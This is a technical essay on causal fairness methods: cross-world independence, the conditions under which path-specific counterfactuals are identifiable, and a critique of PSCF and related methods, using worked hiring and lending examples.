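Cross-world independence is an assumption about how a person's $M$ under one value of $A$ relates to the same person's decision under the other. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) states that randomisation cannot enforce this assumption and that nothing can falsify it. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the independence assumptions behind such effects.

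Andrews and Didelez describe how the assumption could fail on its own. Suppose we want to know how much knee replacement improves quality of life by letting people walk faster, and a gene both damages the natural knee joint and makes surgical wounds scar badly. The gene slows down people who don't have surgery. In people who do, it can't affect the artificial joint, but it reduces quality of life through scarring. Within each group the gene influences only one of the two variables, so it doesn't look like a common cause of both. But it links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, which breaks the assumption. Andrews and Didelez know of no gene with all these properties, though they cite evidence for some of them.

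A hiring version shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of each sex is assertive. Managers recommend only the assertive men, but they recommend women by tossing a coin. The firm interviews every man with a recommendation, but among women with one it interviews only those who are not assertive. Records of sex, recommendations and interviews show that half the women with recommendations get interviews and half the men have recommendations, so the formula gives

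$$E[\hat{Y}_1(M_0)] = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The true value is 0, because anyone who would have had a recommendation as a man is assertive, and the firm would have refused that person as a woman. Half the men get interviews, so the direct effect of being a woman is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, but the formula gives $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. Randomising both sex and recommendations would not reveal the error.

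Causal models usually assume cross-world independence without stating it. For the one-mediator graph, it follows if all the noise terms are independent of each other. Independent noise is a strong assumption. Even for a model with just three yes-or-no variables, Wang and colleagues count 104 constraints that it implies beyond those needed for an average causal effect, most of them cross-world.

Cross-world independence is easier to justify for a fair classifier than in an audit of human decisions. If the classifier is a deterministic function of $A$ and $M$ alone, then $\hat{Y}_1(m)$ is the same number for everyone, and cross-world independence holds automatically. With two mediators that influence each other, it must be assumed again, because it then concerns how one mediator would have responded to the other.

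Some methods avoid the assumption. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives ranges for the effect instead of a single value. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) divides the cause into parts that future trials could change separately. In hiring, randomising the names on applications separately changes the sex that an employer perceives. This works well for the direct path, but it is hard to think of a similar experiment for the influence of sex on a whole career.

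### Why FIO needs less than PSCF

FIO limits only the average unfair effect, which the formula gives from the records alone. PSCF corrects each woman's features, so its result depends on which model is true. Under Model 1 it leaves every woman's recommendation unchanged, and under Model 2 it reverses them all. Half the women get interviews under either model, but the women who get them under Model 1 are the ones who don't under Model 2.

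Chikahara and colleagues list functional assumptions as necessary for PSCF and unnecessary for FIO. This is correct, but FIO still depends on the causal graph and on cross-world independence.

The same problem arises with continuous features. In the linear hiring example, women's ratings were $M = -2 + C + \epsilon_m$ and men's were $M = C + \epsilon_m$. If the noise is symmetric around zero, we can replace the women's equation with $M = -2 + C - \epsilon_m$ without changing the distribution of the data. The woman with $C = 1$, $M = 0$ and $L = 2$ then has $\epsilon_m = -1$ instead of 1. Her corrected rating is 0 instead of 2, and her corrected score is 5 instead of 9. PSCF gave her 9 because it assumed the noise enters both equations with the same sign.

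## Which restrictions on the equations make the counterfactual computable?

The data are consistent with a corrected rating of either 2 or 0 for the woman in the linear hiring example, so getting a single answer requires restricting the form of the structural equations. Some of the usual restrictions are much narrower than others. In the examples below, $A$ is again 1 for women and 0 for men, $M$ is the manager's rating, $C$ is the skills test, and the noise is independent of $A$ and $C$.

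### From straight lines to ranks

The narrowest restriction is the linear equation,

$$M = \theta + \theta_a A + \theta_c C + \epsilon.$$

As in linear PSCF, we estimate the coefficients by regression and get $\epsilon$ by subtracting the fitted value from $M$, so the corrected rating is $M - \theta_a$ for every woman. This assumes that the manager's bias does not grow with the test result.

An additive noise model allows any function in place of the straight line:

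$$M = f(A, C) + \epsilon.$$

If the noise averages zero, $f(A, C)$ is the average rating among people with sex $A$ and test result $C$. Subtraction again gives $\epsilon = M - f(1, C)$, and the corrected rating is $M + f(0, C) - f(1, C)$. The shift can now depend on $C$, but two women with the same test result still get the same shift. This form excludes a manager whose ratings vary more by chance for women than for men.

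Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, prove that additive noise is enough to fix each person's counterfactual, provided that the noise terms are independent, the data include every variable and we know the causal graph. The graph is essential. Suppose the noise terms in the hiring example are standard normal. The records would look exactly the same if the grade of the last post influenced the rating, rather than the other way round:

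$$L = 0.5C + \epsilon'_l, \qquad M = -2A + 0.8C + 0.4L + \epsilon'_m.$$

This model is also linear with additive noise, but no unfair path runs through $L$, so the woman with $C = 1$, $M = 0$ and $L = 2$ keeps her grade of 2. Her corrected rating is still 2, and her corrected score is 7 instead of 9.

A location-scale model lets the spread of the noise vary as well:

$$M = f(A, C) + g(A, C)\,\epsilon, \qquad g > 0.$$

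Here $\epsilon = (M - f)/g$ is the number of standard deviations between a person's rating and the average for people of the same sex with the same test result. A woman who is one standard deviation above the average for women with her test result gets a corrected rating one standard deviation above the average for men with that result. Her corrected rating is always a linear function of her actual rating.

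That excludes many processes on a bounded scale. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and the manager's bias divides a woman's odds, $M/(100 - M)$, by three. Removing the bias turns a rating of 10 into 25, 50 into 75 and 90 into about 96. A post-nonlinear model covers this case:

$$M = h\big(f(A, C) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $h$ is a strictly increasing function that is the same for everyone. We undo $h$ and then subtract, so $\epsilon = h^{-1}(M) - f(A, C)$.

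But a post-nonlinear model can't describe a manager who underrates most women and overrates the best ones. Among people with the same test result, changing $A$ shifts $f$ by the same amount, and since $h$ is increasing, everyone's rating moves in the same direction. The location-scale equation $M = -2A + C + (1 + A)\epsilon$ does describe such a manager, because it gives women with $\epsilon$ above 2 higher ratings than they would have had as men, so neither class of models contains the other.

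*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* describes all of these as special cases of a monotone mechanism, $M = f(A, C, U)$, where $f$ can be any function that strictly increases with a single noise term $U$. We can no longer solve for $U$, because its units can't be determined from the data, but we can recover a person's rank on $U$, which is enough to compute the counterfactual.

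### Matching quantiles

Fix a test result $c$ and write $f_a(u)$ for the rating of someone with $A = a$ and noise $u$. Let $F_a(m)$ be the share of people with $A = a$ and that test result whose rating is at most $m$. Since $f_a$ is strictly increasing, a person in group $a$ has a rating of at most $f_a(u)$ exactly when their noise is at most $u$. Therefore

$$F_a(f_a(u)) = P(U \leq u \mid A = a, C = c) = P(U \leq u).$$

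The last step holds because the noise is independent of $A$ and $C$. The result does not depend on $a$, so $F_1(f_1(u)) = F_0(f_0(u))$. For a woman whose actual rating is $m = f_1(u)$, the rating she would have had as a man is

$$f_0(u) = F_0^{-1}(F_1(m)).$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the records. The inverse exists if ratings are continuous and have no gaps. A woman whose rating is at the 84th percentile among women with her test result is assigned the 84th-percentile rating among men with that result. With standard normal noise, the woman in the hiring example is at this percentile, and the corresponding rating for men is 2, the same value that linear PSCF gives.

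Correcting the grade of her last post requires a second round of matching. Her grade of 2 puts her at the 84th percentile among women with her test result and a rating of 0. The arrow from $A$ to $L$ is fair, so her corrected grade is the 84th percentile among women with the same test result and a rating of 2, which is 3. But only about one woman in 740 with her test result has a rating of 2 or more. Matching quantiles requires enough such women in the data, whereas a linear model extrapolates to them from the others.

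Monotonicity excludes any trait that helps one group and hurts the other, such as assertiveness in a trade where it raises men's ratings and lowers women's. It also excludes cases where different hidden factors matter for each group. Suppose a manager rates men on technical skill and women on friendliness, and the two are unrelated. Then a woman's rating is no evidence about the rating she would have had as a man.

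Data can sometimes refute the narrower classes. For example, if the residuals vary more among women than among men, the noise is not additive. But data on a single continuous feature cannot refute monotonicity, because the equation $M = F_a^{-1}(U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, is monotone and reproduces any distributions of ratings. Passing the narrower tests doesn't prove much either, because when the noise is symmetric, a model that reverses the noise's sign for women also passes them.

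*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* points out that monotonicity prevents individuals from changing rank when we intervene, and considers this important for fairness. That may be a good argument for rank matching as a policy, but it is not evidence that people would actually have kept their ranks.

### Categories and groups of features

The proof fails for categories, because a feature with two values cannot strictly increase with a continuous noise variable $U$. Suppose that two thirds of men and one third of women have a manager's recommendation. The closest thing to a strictly monotone mechanism uses thresholds. With $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, men get a recommendation if $U$ is above $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and women if it is above $\tfrac{2}{3}$. A woman with a recommendation would certainly have had one as a man. A woman without one has $U$ somewhere between 0 and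 $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so as a man she would have had one with probability one half. Monotonicity determines that one third of all women would gain a recommendation as men, but it doesn't identify which of the women without one they are.

For categories without a natural order, even that much depends on an arbitrary choice. Marital status, which PSCF-VAE corrects in the Adult dataset, is a good example. Suppose the shares are:

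| | Never married | Divorced | Married |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Men | 30% | 10% | 60% |

If we rank the categories as in the table, divorced women occupy ranks 40 to 60. Men with those ranks are all married, so a divorced woman would certainly have been married had she been a man. If we put divorced people first instead, divorced women occupy ranks 0 to 20. Half the men with those ranks are divorced and the other half have never married, so she would certainly not have been married.

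Groups of continuous features have a similar problem. Suppose hours and pay are independent and normally distributed among both women and men, and we measure each in standard deviations from the group's average. Consider a woman who is one standard deviation above average in hours and average in pay. In one model, she would have had the same standardized values if she had been a man. Another model rotates the women's noise by a quarter turn, so that as a man she would have had average hours and pay one standard deviation above average. Both models fit the same data, and we can recover the noise exactly in both, so invertibility alone isn't enough to determine the counterfactual. We could match quantiles for hours first and then for pay among people with the same hours, but the reverse order can give a different answer.

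*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* avoids choosing an order. It calls an equation with several noise terms monotone if, for any two noise vectors,

$$\big(f(u_1) - f(u_2)\big) \cdot (u_1 - u_2) \geq 0.$$

For a quarter turn this product is exactly zero, so the definition alone does not exclude it. The theorem requires more:

- The features and their noise have the same number of dimensions.
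- The noise is independent of the features' direct causes.
- Noise and features both have positive, bounded densities on bounded, open, convex regions.
- The equation is the optimal transport map from noise to features, which is the map that turns one distribution into the other with the smallest average squared distance. The dynamic version reaches it through a gradual flow, which a neural network can learn.

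Under these conditions, the equation is monotone, invertible almost everywhere and unique for the given distributions of noise and features. The paper acknowledges that the choice of noise distribution leaves some indeterminacy. With one feature, this choice makes no difference because only ranks matter, but with several it can change the counterfactual. Categorical features have no density, so the paper suggests adding mild continuous noise to the data. For marital status, one would still have to place the categories on a scale before adding the noise.

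The paper also states that the map from a person's actual features to their counterfactual ones is monotone whenever the equations are, which is true for one feature but can fail for two. Let the noise $(u_1, u_2)$ be uniform on a large disc, and let the features be $(u_1, u_2/10)$ for women and $(2u_1 + u_2, u_1 + u_2)$ for men. Both equations meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose one woman is two points ahead of another on the first feature and one point behind on the second. Her counterfactual features as a man would then be six and eight points behind the other woman's. The product of these differences is $2 \times (-6) + (-1) \times (-8) = -4$, but a monotone map cannot give a negative product. Optimal transport gives each person a single counterfactual here, but it does not guarantee that people keep their order on each feature.

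Computing the counterfactual depends mostly on the last condition, but there is no obvious reason why managers and labour markets should produce people's features by the map with the smallest squared distance.

### Relabelled noise and reversed ranks

We do not need the true noise terms to compute counterfactuals. If we replace $M = C + \epsilon$ with $M = C + \ln V$, where $V = e^\epsilon$, every counterfactual stays the same. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, turn this observation into a general criterion. Two models with the same causal order are exogenously isomorphic if, for each variable, there is a one-to-one function $\psi_i$ that converts the noise of one model into the noise of the other and satisfies

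$$f'_i(v, \psi_i(u_i)) = f_i(v, u_i)$$

for every value $v$ of the earlier variables. Isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual. The important restriction is that $\psi_i$ cannot depend on $v$. Reversing the sign of the noise for everyone is a harmless relabelling, but reversing it only for women is not.

Chen and Du prove such a result for triangular monotonic models, in which the variables have a causal order and each is monotone in its own noise term. They describe it as a stronger version of the known result that, with independent noise terms, the graph and the data determine the effect of every intervention. The stronger result holds because, if two triangular monotonic models fit the same data, pairing noise values of equal rank gives the required $\psi_i$ for each variable. Both models therefore give the same result for every counterfactual, including the one about the woman's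 rating.

Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, ask what remains if the same noise can have opposite effects in different circumstances. Their example is physical contact, where the same small push can move an object in opposite directions. Their class of non-monotone triangular models has three conditions:

1. The variables follow a fixed causal order, and the noise determines all of them.
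2. Once we fix the earlier variables, each equation is a one-to-one function of its own noise term.
3. For every other model with the same order and the same distribution of data, the function that converts one model's noise into the other's does not depend on the earlier variables.

Tan and colleagues prove that, for two models that satisfy the second condition and fit the same data, the third condition is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. They also show that the second condition is not enough. With standard normal noise, $Y = U$ and $Y = \mathrm{sgn}(X)\,U$ produce the same data, but changing $X$ from 1 to $-1$ leaves $Y$ unchanged in the first model and reverses its sign in the second.

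The theorem is correct but less helpful than it sounds. Taken literally, the third condition excludes every model in which a variable has a cause and continuous noise, since we can always build a rival by reversing the ranks of the noise for one value of that cause. The condition makes sense only if we have already done the hard part, which is deciding which rival models to consider.

Tan and colleagues also built a neural network that learns whether the noise raises or lowers the outcome for each setting of the earlier variables. In simulations where this direction reversed abruptly, its mean squared error for counterfactuals was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for the monotone method. The network cannot have learned the directions from the data alone, because it also contains flexible increasing functions that could fit the data with either direction. The directions presumably come from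 a training penalty that favours equations that stretch the noise by similar amounts in every setting. This penalty can detect a reversal if the noise is skewed, because the reversal produces a mirror image in the data, but not if the noise is symmetric, because the mirror image is then identical to the original.

We can also compute the counterfactual when we know that ranks reverse between groups, which may be more useful for fairness. If we have good reason to think that a trait raises men in the rankings exactly as much as it lowers women, we can match the 84th percentile of women with the 16th percentile of men. We need to know how ranks correspond between groups, but they don't have to be equal.

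### Does PSCF assume additive noise?

Chikahara and colleagues write that PSCF assumes an additive noise model for every variable, which they consider impractical. Chiappa and Gillam present the method as "widely applicable to complex, non-linear scenarios". The two descriptions fit different versions of PSCF.

Linear PSCF assumes additive noise. So does the first remedy that Chiappa and Gillam propose for a mismatch between model and data. It adds the latent variable $H_m$ to the linear equation for $M$, alongside the noise term, to deal with a missing nonlinear term in $A$ and $C$. PSCF-VAE does not assume additive noise, because its decoder can combine $H_m$ with $A$ in any way.

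Because of this flexibility, PSCF-VAE no longer has a unique answer. Replacing $H_m$ with $-H_m$ for women only, in both the encoder and decoder of a trained model, does not change how well the model fits the data, because the bell curve for $H_m$ is symmetric. The MMD penalty does not change either if the latent values follow that bell curve in both groups, as intended. But the corrected ratings change. In the earlier example, where half the variance of each noise term came from $H$, the woman's average corrected rating falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

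This can happen even if the true noise is additive, because the decoder can represent the reversed version. Anyone who relies on additive noise should therefore build it into the decoder. A network that uses the same weights for women and men may tend to learn similar functions for both, but training does not guarantee this. Chikahara and colleagues report that PSCF achieved individual-level fairness on data that met its functional assumptions.

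They overstate how much depends on those assumptions, though. Their example of an equation that an additive noise model cannot express is the number of an applicant's children,

$$D = A + U \cdot Q,$$

where $Q$ is the applicant's qualifications and, in their notation, $A$ is 1 for men. The noise is multiplied by $Q$, so this is indeed not an additive noise model. But whenever $Q$ is not zero, we can solve for $U = (D - A)/Q$. Additive noise is sufficient for recovering the noise term, but it is not necessary.

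In this example we do not even need $U$, because the product $U \cdot Q$ is the same in both worlds. Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 therefore always adds exactly one child, even when $Q$ is zero. A woman with $Q = 2$ and three children has $U = 1.5$, and as a man she would have had $1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$. A method that wrongly assumed additive noise would estimate the average difference between men and women with the same qualifications, which is one, and would give every applicant the right counterfactual. It could fail if the effect of the noise depended on $A$, as in $D = A + (1 + A)U$, where changing $A$ from 0 to 1 adds $1 + U$. For PSCF, how the sensitive attribute changes the effect of the noise matters more than how other variables change it, as long as $A$ does not influence them.

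Chikahara and colleagues also argue that the assumption limits PSCF because newer methods for learning causal graphs need much weaker assumptions, such as the post-nonlinear model. But a post-nonlinear model also determines the counterfactual, so a version of PSCF could use it.

### What later fairness methods assume instead

*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) computes path-specific counterfactuals with causal normalizing flows. A flow is a single invertible neural network $T$ that converts all of a person's features into noise terms, following the causal order. To find the loan that a bank would have offered a woman had it taken her for a man, the method first computes her noise terms. It then changes her sex, holds her other characteristics and the loan's noise term fixed, and runs the network backwards.

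Because the network is invertible, a person's noise terms can be computed exactly from her features, and none have to be sampled. Setting sex to a woman's actual value therefore returns her observed features, which PSCF-VAE does not guarantee. Using New York mortgage records from 2017, Majumdar and colleagues estimate that women would have received about $29,000 more if they had been men. The direct path accounts for nearly $7,000 of that difference.

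Majumdar and colleagues state two assumptions: no hidden common causes, and overlap, meaning that the imposed values also occur in the data. Invertibility alone is not enough, as the quarter turn showed. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* lists the theory behind causal normalizing flows among the results that rely on monotonicity, so the method also needs rank preservation to compute the difference in loan size for each applicant, though not to compute the average difference. Majumdar and colleagues also treat all the applicant's characteristics as one block, without specifying how they influence each other. The total effect may therefore depend on the order in which the network processes them.

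One proposal is for banks to check the counterfactuals by offering the adjusted loan terms to small groups of customers. This would show how customers respond to different terms, but not what the bank would have offered a particular woman had she been a man.

Other methods do not require invertible equations. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) represents each structural equation by a neural network with random inputs, and trains another network to infer those inputs from a person's features. Kher and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not identify the counterfactual in the vast majority of cases. They therefore use a "near-world" penalty that favours counterfactuals as close as possible to the person's actual features.

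Matching people to minimize the total squared distance between their ratings is closely related to preserving ranks. Suppose two women have ratings of 0 and 2, and two comparable men have ratings of 2 and 4. Preserving ranks moves each woman by two points, for a total squared distance of 8. Reversing the ranks moves the lower-rated woman by four points and leaves the other where she is, for a total of 16. For a single continuous feature, matching quantiles always gives the smallest average squared distance.

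Preferring small changes is convenient, but it isn't neutral in a fairness assessment. In the example where half the men and half the women have a recommendation, the nearest world is the one in which sex makes no difference to anyone, so the penalty would select Model 1, with a PIU of 0, over Model 2, with a PIU of 1. This assumption favors an employer accused of discrimination, and an applicant might reasonably object to it.

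*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* assumes less about most of the noise because it redraws that noise. It does assume that a known function $\psi$ gives the person's latent context exactly, $V = \psi(X, S)$, where $X$ is the observed features and $S$ the sensitive attribute. A prediction is then counterfactually fair if, among people with the same $V$, it has the same distribution in every group. Matching quantiles again gives the most accurate fair prediction. Suppose a student's predicted grade is at the 84th percentile for women of her ability. If the 84th percentile at that ability is 12 for women and 14 for men, and half the students are women, her fair prediction is the average, 13.

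Here the matching makes the distributions equal while changing the predictions as little as possible. It does not estimate what grade she would have had as a man. The assumption about individuals is now in $\psi$, which the paper takes as given. Whoever supplies $\psi$ has to know how to infer women's and men's ability from their features on the same scale, which is the original problem in a different form. The method also removes all of the influence of $S$, including its influence along fair paths.

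In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) don't ask the user for equations or even a causal graph. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. For each one, they generated a biased dataset and then recomputed the outcomes with the same noise but without the arrows that leave the sensitive attribute. The network learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. Given a real dataset, it in effect averages over the simulated models that could have produced the data.

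In FairPFN, the functional assumption is in the simulator. Each simulated variable is $z(w \cdot x + \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the values of its causes and $w$ their weights. The function $z$ is the identity, the hyperbolic tangent or a function that replaces negative values with zero. With the first two, this is a post-nonlinear equation, so the variable always increases with the noise. With the third, a value of zero does not determine the noise exactly, so only a distribution of counterfactuals can be computed. FairPFN handles binary sensitive attributes that have no causes of their own. It removes their total effect, including any effect along fair paths, so it does not achieve path-specific fairness.

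Han and colleagues apply the same approach to counterfactuals in general, with a simulator that contains only additive noise models. Their network outputs a distribution, which stays spread out when several causal graphs fit the data and imply different answers. With enough data and only one possible graph, the ideal prediction narrows to a single value because every simulated model had additive noise. If the simulator had also included models that reverse the noise for one group, the distribution would have still covered both answers, however much data the network received.

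## What happens to fairness when the assumed equations are wrong?

Assuming additive noise gives PSCF a single answer for each person, but that answer can be wrong if the true equations have another form. Chiappa warns that if the assumed and actual equations differ strongly, PSCF will most likely not remove all the unfairness. Any influence of $A$ that the fitted equation misses ends up in the estimated noise, which PSCF carries into the corrected features. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* concludes more generally that a supposedly fair classifier built with a causal fairness method will be unfair in use if the world does not satisfy the method's assumptions.

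### A missing term in the equation

Suppose the manager's bias grows with the test result, so that $M = C - 2AC + \epsilon$, with $A = 1$ for women. Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex have $C = 1$ and the other half $C = 3$. The firm fits a linear equation without the product $AC$. The best fit predicts a rating of $-2$ for every woman and $2$ for every man, so the firm adds four points to every woman's rating.

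| | $C = 1$ | $C = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average rating | −1 | −3 |
| Women's average in the fitted equation | −2 | −2 |
| Average of women's estimated noise | 1 | −1 |
| Women's average corrected rating | 3 | 1 |
| Men's average rating | 1 | 3 |

After the correction, women with the lower test result are two points ahead of comparable men, and women with the higher result are two points behind. The correction is right on average, since both sexes now have a mean of 2, but sex still affects nearly everyone's rating.

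PSCF-VAE uses only one part of the noise, $H_m$, and penalises differences in its distribution between women and men. Using $H_m$ does not help without this penalty. When Chiappa fitted a model with $H_m$ but no penalty, $H_m$ was close to the original noise estimate and still depended on $A$.

In her example the two distributions visibly differ, so a penalty on the difference can reduce it. But in the table above, the missing term adds 1 to the estimated noise of half the women and subtracts 1 from that of the other half. It does the same to the men, but at the opposite test results, so the overall distributions are identical and the penalty is zero. To find the error, the firm would have to compare women and men with the same test result. PSCF-VAE would probably avoid this mistake, but only because its networks can learn the product $AC$.

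### One error that the data reveal and one that they don't

Independence also does not determine how a woman's noise relates to the noise she would have had as a man. Two examples show how much this matters. In both, $U$ is standard normal and independent of $A$, the path through $M$ is unfair, and one woman has $M = 3$. The average of $M$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, so a firm that assumes additive noise subtracts one point and gives her a corrected rating of 2.

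Suppose first that the true equation is

$$M = A + (1 + A)U.$$

Then $3 = 1 + 2U$, so $U = 1$, and she would have had a rating of 1 as a man. The firm's answer is wrong, but the firm can discover this from the residuals. Their standard deviation is 2 among women and 1 among men, whereas additive noise requires the two to be equal. With only thirty women and thirty men, a standard test would detect the difference more than nine times in ten.

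Now suppose that

$$M = A + (1 - 2A)U.$$

For women this is $M = 1 - U$. The woman with $M = 3$ has $U = -2$, so as a man her rating would have been $-2$. But $1 - U$ has the same distribution as $1 + U$, so the additive model fits perfectly. No test on the data can detect the error, and neither could an experiment that randomly assigned $A$.

The errors have different effects on decisions. Suppose the firm interviews anyone whose corrected rating is at least 1, a threshold that 16% of men meet.

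| True equation | Corrected rating | Women interviewed | PIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = A + U$ | $U$ | 16% | 0% |
| $M = A + (1 + A)U$ | $2U$ | 31% | 15% |
| $M = A + (1 - 2A)U$ | $-U$ | 16% | 32% |

An auditor who compared interview rates would notice a problem in the second row. The error in the third row is larger, but the auditor would miss it because the rates are equal. In that row, every woman who would have been interviewed as a man is refused, and the interviews go to women who would have been refused as men.

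Forcing the latent variable to be independent of $A$ does not settle either case. In the first, a latent variable equal to $U$ is independent of $A$ and gives the right answer, 1. A latent variable that equals $U$ for men and $-U$ for women is also independent of $A$, but gives $-1$. A latent variable that is 0 for everybody is independent of $A$ as well, and gives the men's average, 0. A firm that notices the unequal spread and switches to a location-scale model gets the right answer only if it also gets the sign of $U$'s coefficient right, because $M = A + (1 - 3A)U$ fits the same data and implies $-1$.

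It is worth asking when the additive correction is better than ignoring the individual altogether and giving every woman the men's average. Suppose that $M$ is $1 + V$ for someone as a woman and $U$ for the same person as a man, where both noise terms are standard normal and have correlation $r$. The additive correction gives her $V$, and its mean squared error is

$$E[(V - U)^2] = 2(1 - r).$$

The men's average has a mean squared error of 1. The additive correction is therefore more accurate only if $r$ is above one half, and the data provide no information about $r$. PSCF's main advantage over FIO is that it keeps individual information, but this information can make the estimates worse.

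### The synthetic hiring experiment

Chikahara and colleagues tested PSCF on simulated data in which the noise is not additive. With simulated data, the true equations are known, so one can compute what would have happened to each applicant. The simulated job requires physical strength. In this experiment $A$ is 1 for men, $Q$ is qualifications, $D$ is the number of children and $M$ is strength:

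$$Q = \lfloor U_Q \rfloor, \quad D = A + \lfloor 0.5\,Q\,U_D \rfloor, \quad M = 3A + 0.4\,Q\,U_M.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. $A$ is 1 with probability 0.6, and $U_Q$ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 5. $U_D$ and $U_M$ follow normal distributions cut off below 0.1 and above 3. The chance that the firm hires an applicant is the logistic function of $-10 + 5A + Q + D + M$. The direct path and the path through children are unfair, while the path through strength is fair. By these equations, being a man rather than a woman along the unfair paths raises the chance of being hired by roughly 18 percentage points on average. (The data are not meant to be realistic: $Q$ is often negative, and so about a third of the women have a negative number of children.)

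Chikahara and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, each time with new data on 5,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. Besides accuracy, they measured the average unfair effect, PIU, an upper limit on PIU, and how much the unfair effect varied between groups of people with identical features.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.2 ± 0.9% | nothing done to reduce it |
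| FIO | 84.8 ± 0.6% | average near zero, other measures clearly above zero |
| Chikahara and colleagues' own method, which limits PIU | 80.0 ± 0.9% | all measures near zero |
| Leaving out $A$ and $D$ | 76.9 ± 1.3% | exactly zero |
| PSCF | 74.8 ± 1.6% | large variation between groups |

PSCF performed worst. It was less accurate than a classifier that ignores sex and children, and apparently also unfair. Chikahara and colleagues attribute the unfairness to the multiplied noise in the equations for $D$ and $M$, which violates the assumption of additive noise.

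### Why did PSCF fail?

This explanation doesn't fit the equations. Changing $A$ shifts $D$ by exactly one child for every applicant, as it does in the simpler equation $D = A + U \cdot Q$. A method that wrongly assumed additive noise would therefore still correct every applicant's $D$ perfectly. Even a plain linear regression would do this, because $A$ is independent of $Q$. The equation for $M$ does not matter, since strength needs no correction.

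The way Chikahara and colleagues ran PSCF is a likelier cause. PSCF-VAE infers each person's latent variable from their own features, using 500 draws. In their appendix, Chikahara and colleagues describe drawing it instead from its general distribution, which is the same for all applicants, and using five draws. This omits the abduction step. For a man with $Q = 4$ and five children, the correct value had he been a woman is four children, but this version of PSCF gives a random number between zero and five, regardless of how many children he has.

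If the code followed this description, the tested classifier could not have been unfair in the sense that PIU measures. It predicts with $A = 0$ for everyone and draws $D$ from $A = 0$ and $Q$ alone, so the applicant's own sex affects the prediction only through strength, which is the fair path. Changing $A$ along the unfair paths would not change any decision, as long as the applicant kept the same random draws, even if the learned equations were badly wrong. Chikahara and colleagues similarly say that in another of their experiments, where only the direct path is unfair, PSCF's unfairness is exactly zero because it sets $A$ to 0 for all applicants.

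PSCF's reported unfairness is calculated differently from that of the other methods. For the other methods, the calculation compares an applicant's decisions with $A = 0$ and with $A = 1$ along the unfair paths. For PSCF, it counts how often the method's prediction disagrees with a second prediction made in the same way from the true equations. This measures errors in the learned equations, not the effect of $A$. It may also include differences due to chance. If the two predictions use separate random draws, an applicant with a 50% chance of being hired gets different results half the time, even when PSCF has learned the equations perfectly. Such disagreements are common among borderline applicants and rare among the very strong or very weak, so they would also produce variation between groups.

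The low accuracy can also be explained without a violated assumption. The labels record decisions that favoured men, and PSCF predicts every man's result as if he were a woman along the unfair paths, so it must disagree with some labels. Replacing $D$ with a random number adds more errors. The classifier that leaves out $A$ and $D$ avoids both problems because it learns from the labels how applicants with a given $Q$ and $M$ fared on average.

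### The control test

Chikahara and colleagues also ran PSCF on data that do have additive noise:

$$D = A + \lfloor 0.1\,Q \rfloor + \lfloor U_D \rfloor, \qquad M = 3A + \lfloor 0.4\,Q \rfloor + \lfloor U_M \rfloor,$$

where $U_D$ and $U_M$ are now normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. PSCF and their own method both reached an accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 80.0% without a constraint, and both had a PIU much closer to zero than the unconstrained classifier. They conclude that PSCF is individually fair when its assumption holds.

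The control test cannot establish that additive noise made the difference, because $D$ also varies much less in the control data among people with the same sex and qualifications. For applicants with $Q = 4$, its standard deviation is about 1.4 in the first dataset and 0.6 in the control data. A randomly drawn $D$ is therefore seldom far from the true one in the control test, so PSCF's prediction would be close to the one from the true equations even without abduction.

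The experiment therefore shows that one version of PSCF, which seems to have ignored the applicants' own data on $D$, performed badly. It is not good evidence that violating the additive-noise assumption made PSCF unfair. Such a violation can make PSCF unfair, as the equation $M = A + (1 - 2A)U$ shows, but a proper test would need equations in which $A$ changes the effect of the noise. It would also require inferring each applicant's latent variable from their own record, then comparing the corrected features with the true counterfactual ones.

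### Noise terms with a hidden common cause

So far the form of an equation was wrong. PSCF also assumes that the noise terms of different features are independent, which fails if something unrecorded influences two of them. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how much damage this does to ordinary counterfactual fairness. They kept additive noise and let the noise terms correlate. For two features, the method has four steps:

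1. Fit the equations as if the noise terms were uncorrelated, and train a predictor that uses only the estimated noise.
2. Fit the same equations again with the correlation fixed at some value $p$.
3. Compute each person's counterfactual features from the second model.
4. Feed these features into the first model and its predictor, and average the squared change in the prediction.

If $p = 0$, the two models coincide. The data generally cannot determine $p$, so Kilbertus and colleagues try a range of values and leave it to experts to judge which are plausible. With more than two features, they limit the size of every correlation and search within that limit for the combination that causes the most unfairness. The correlations cannot always all reach the limit. For example, if one noise term correlates equally with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed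 0.71.

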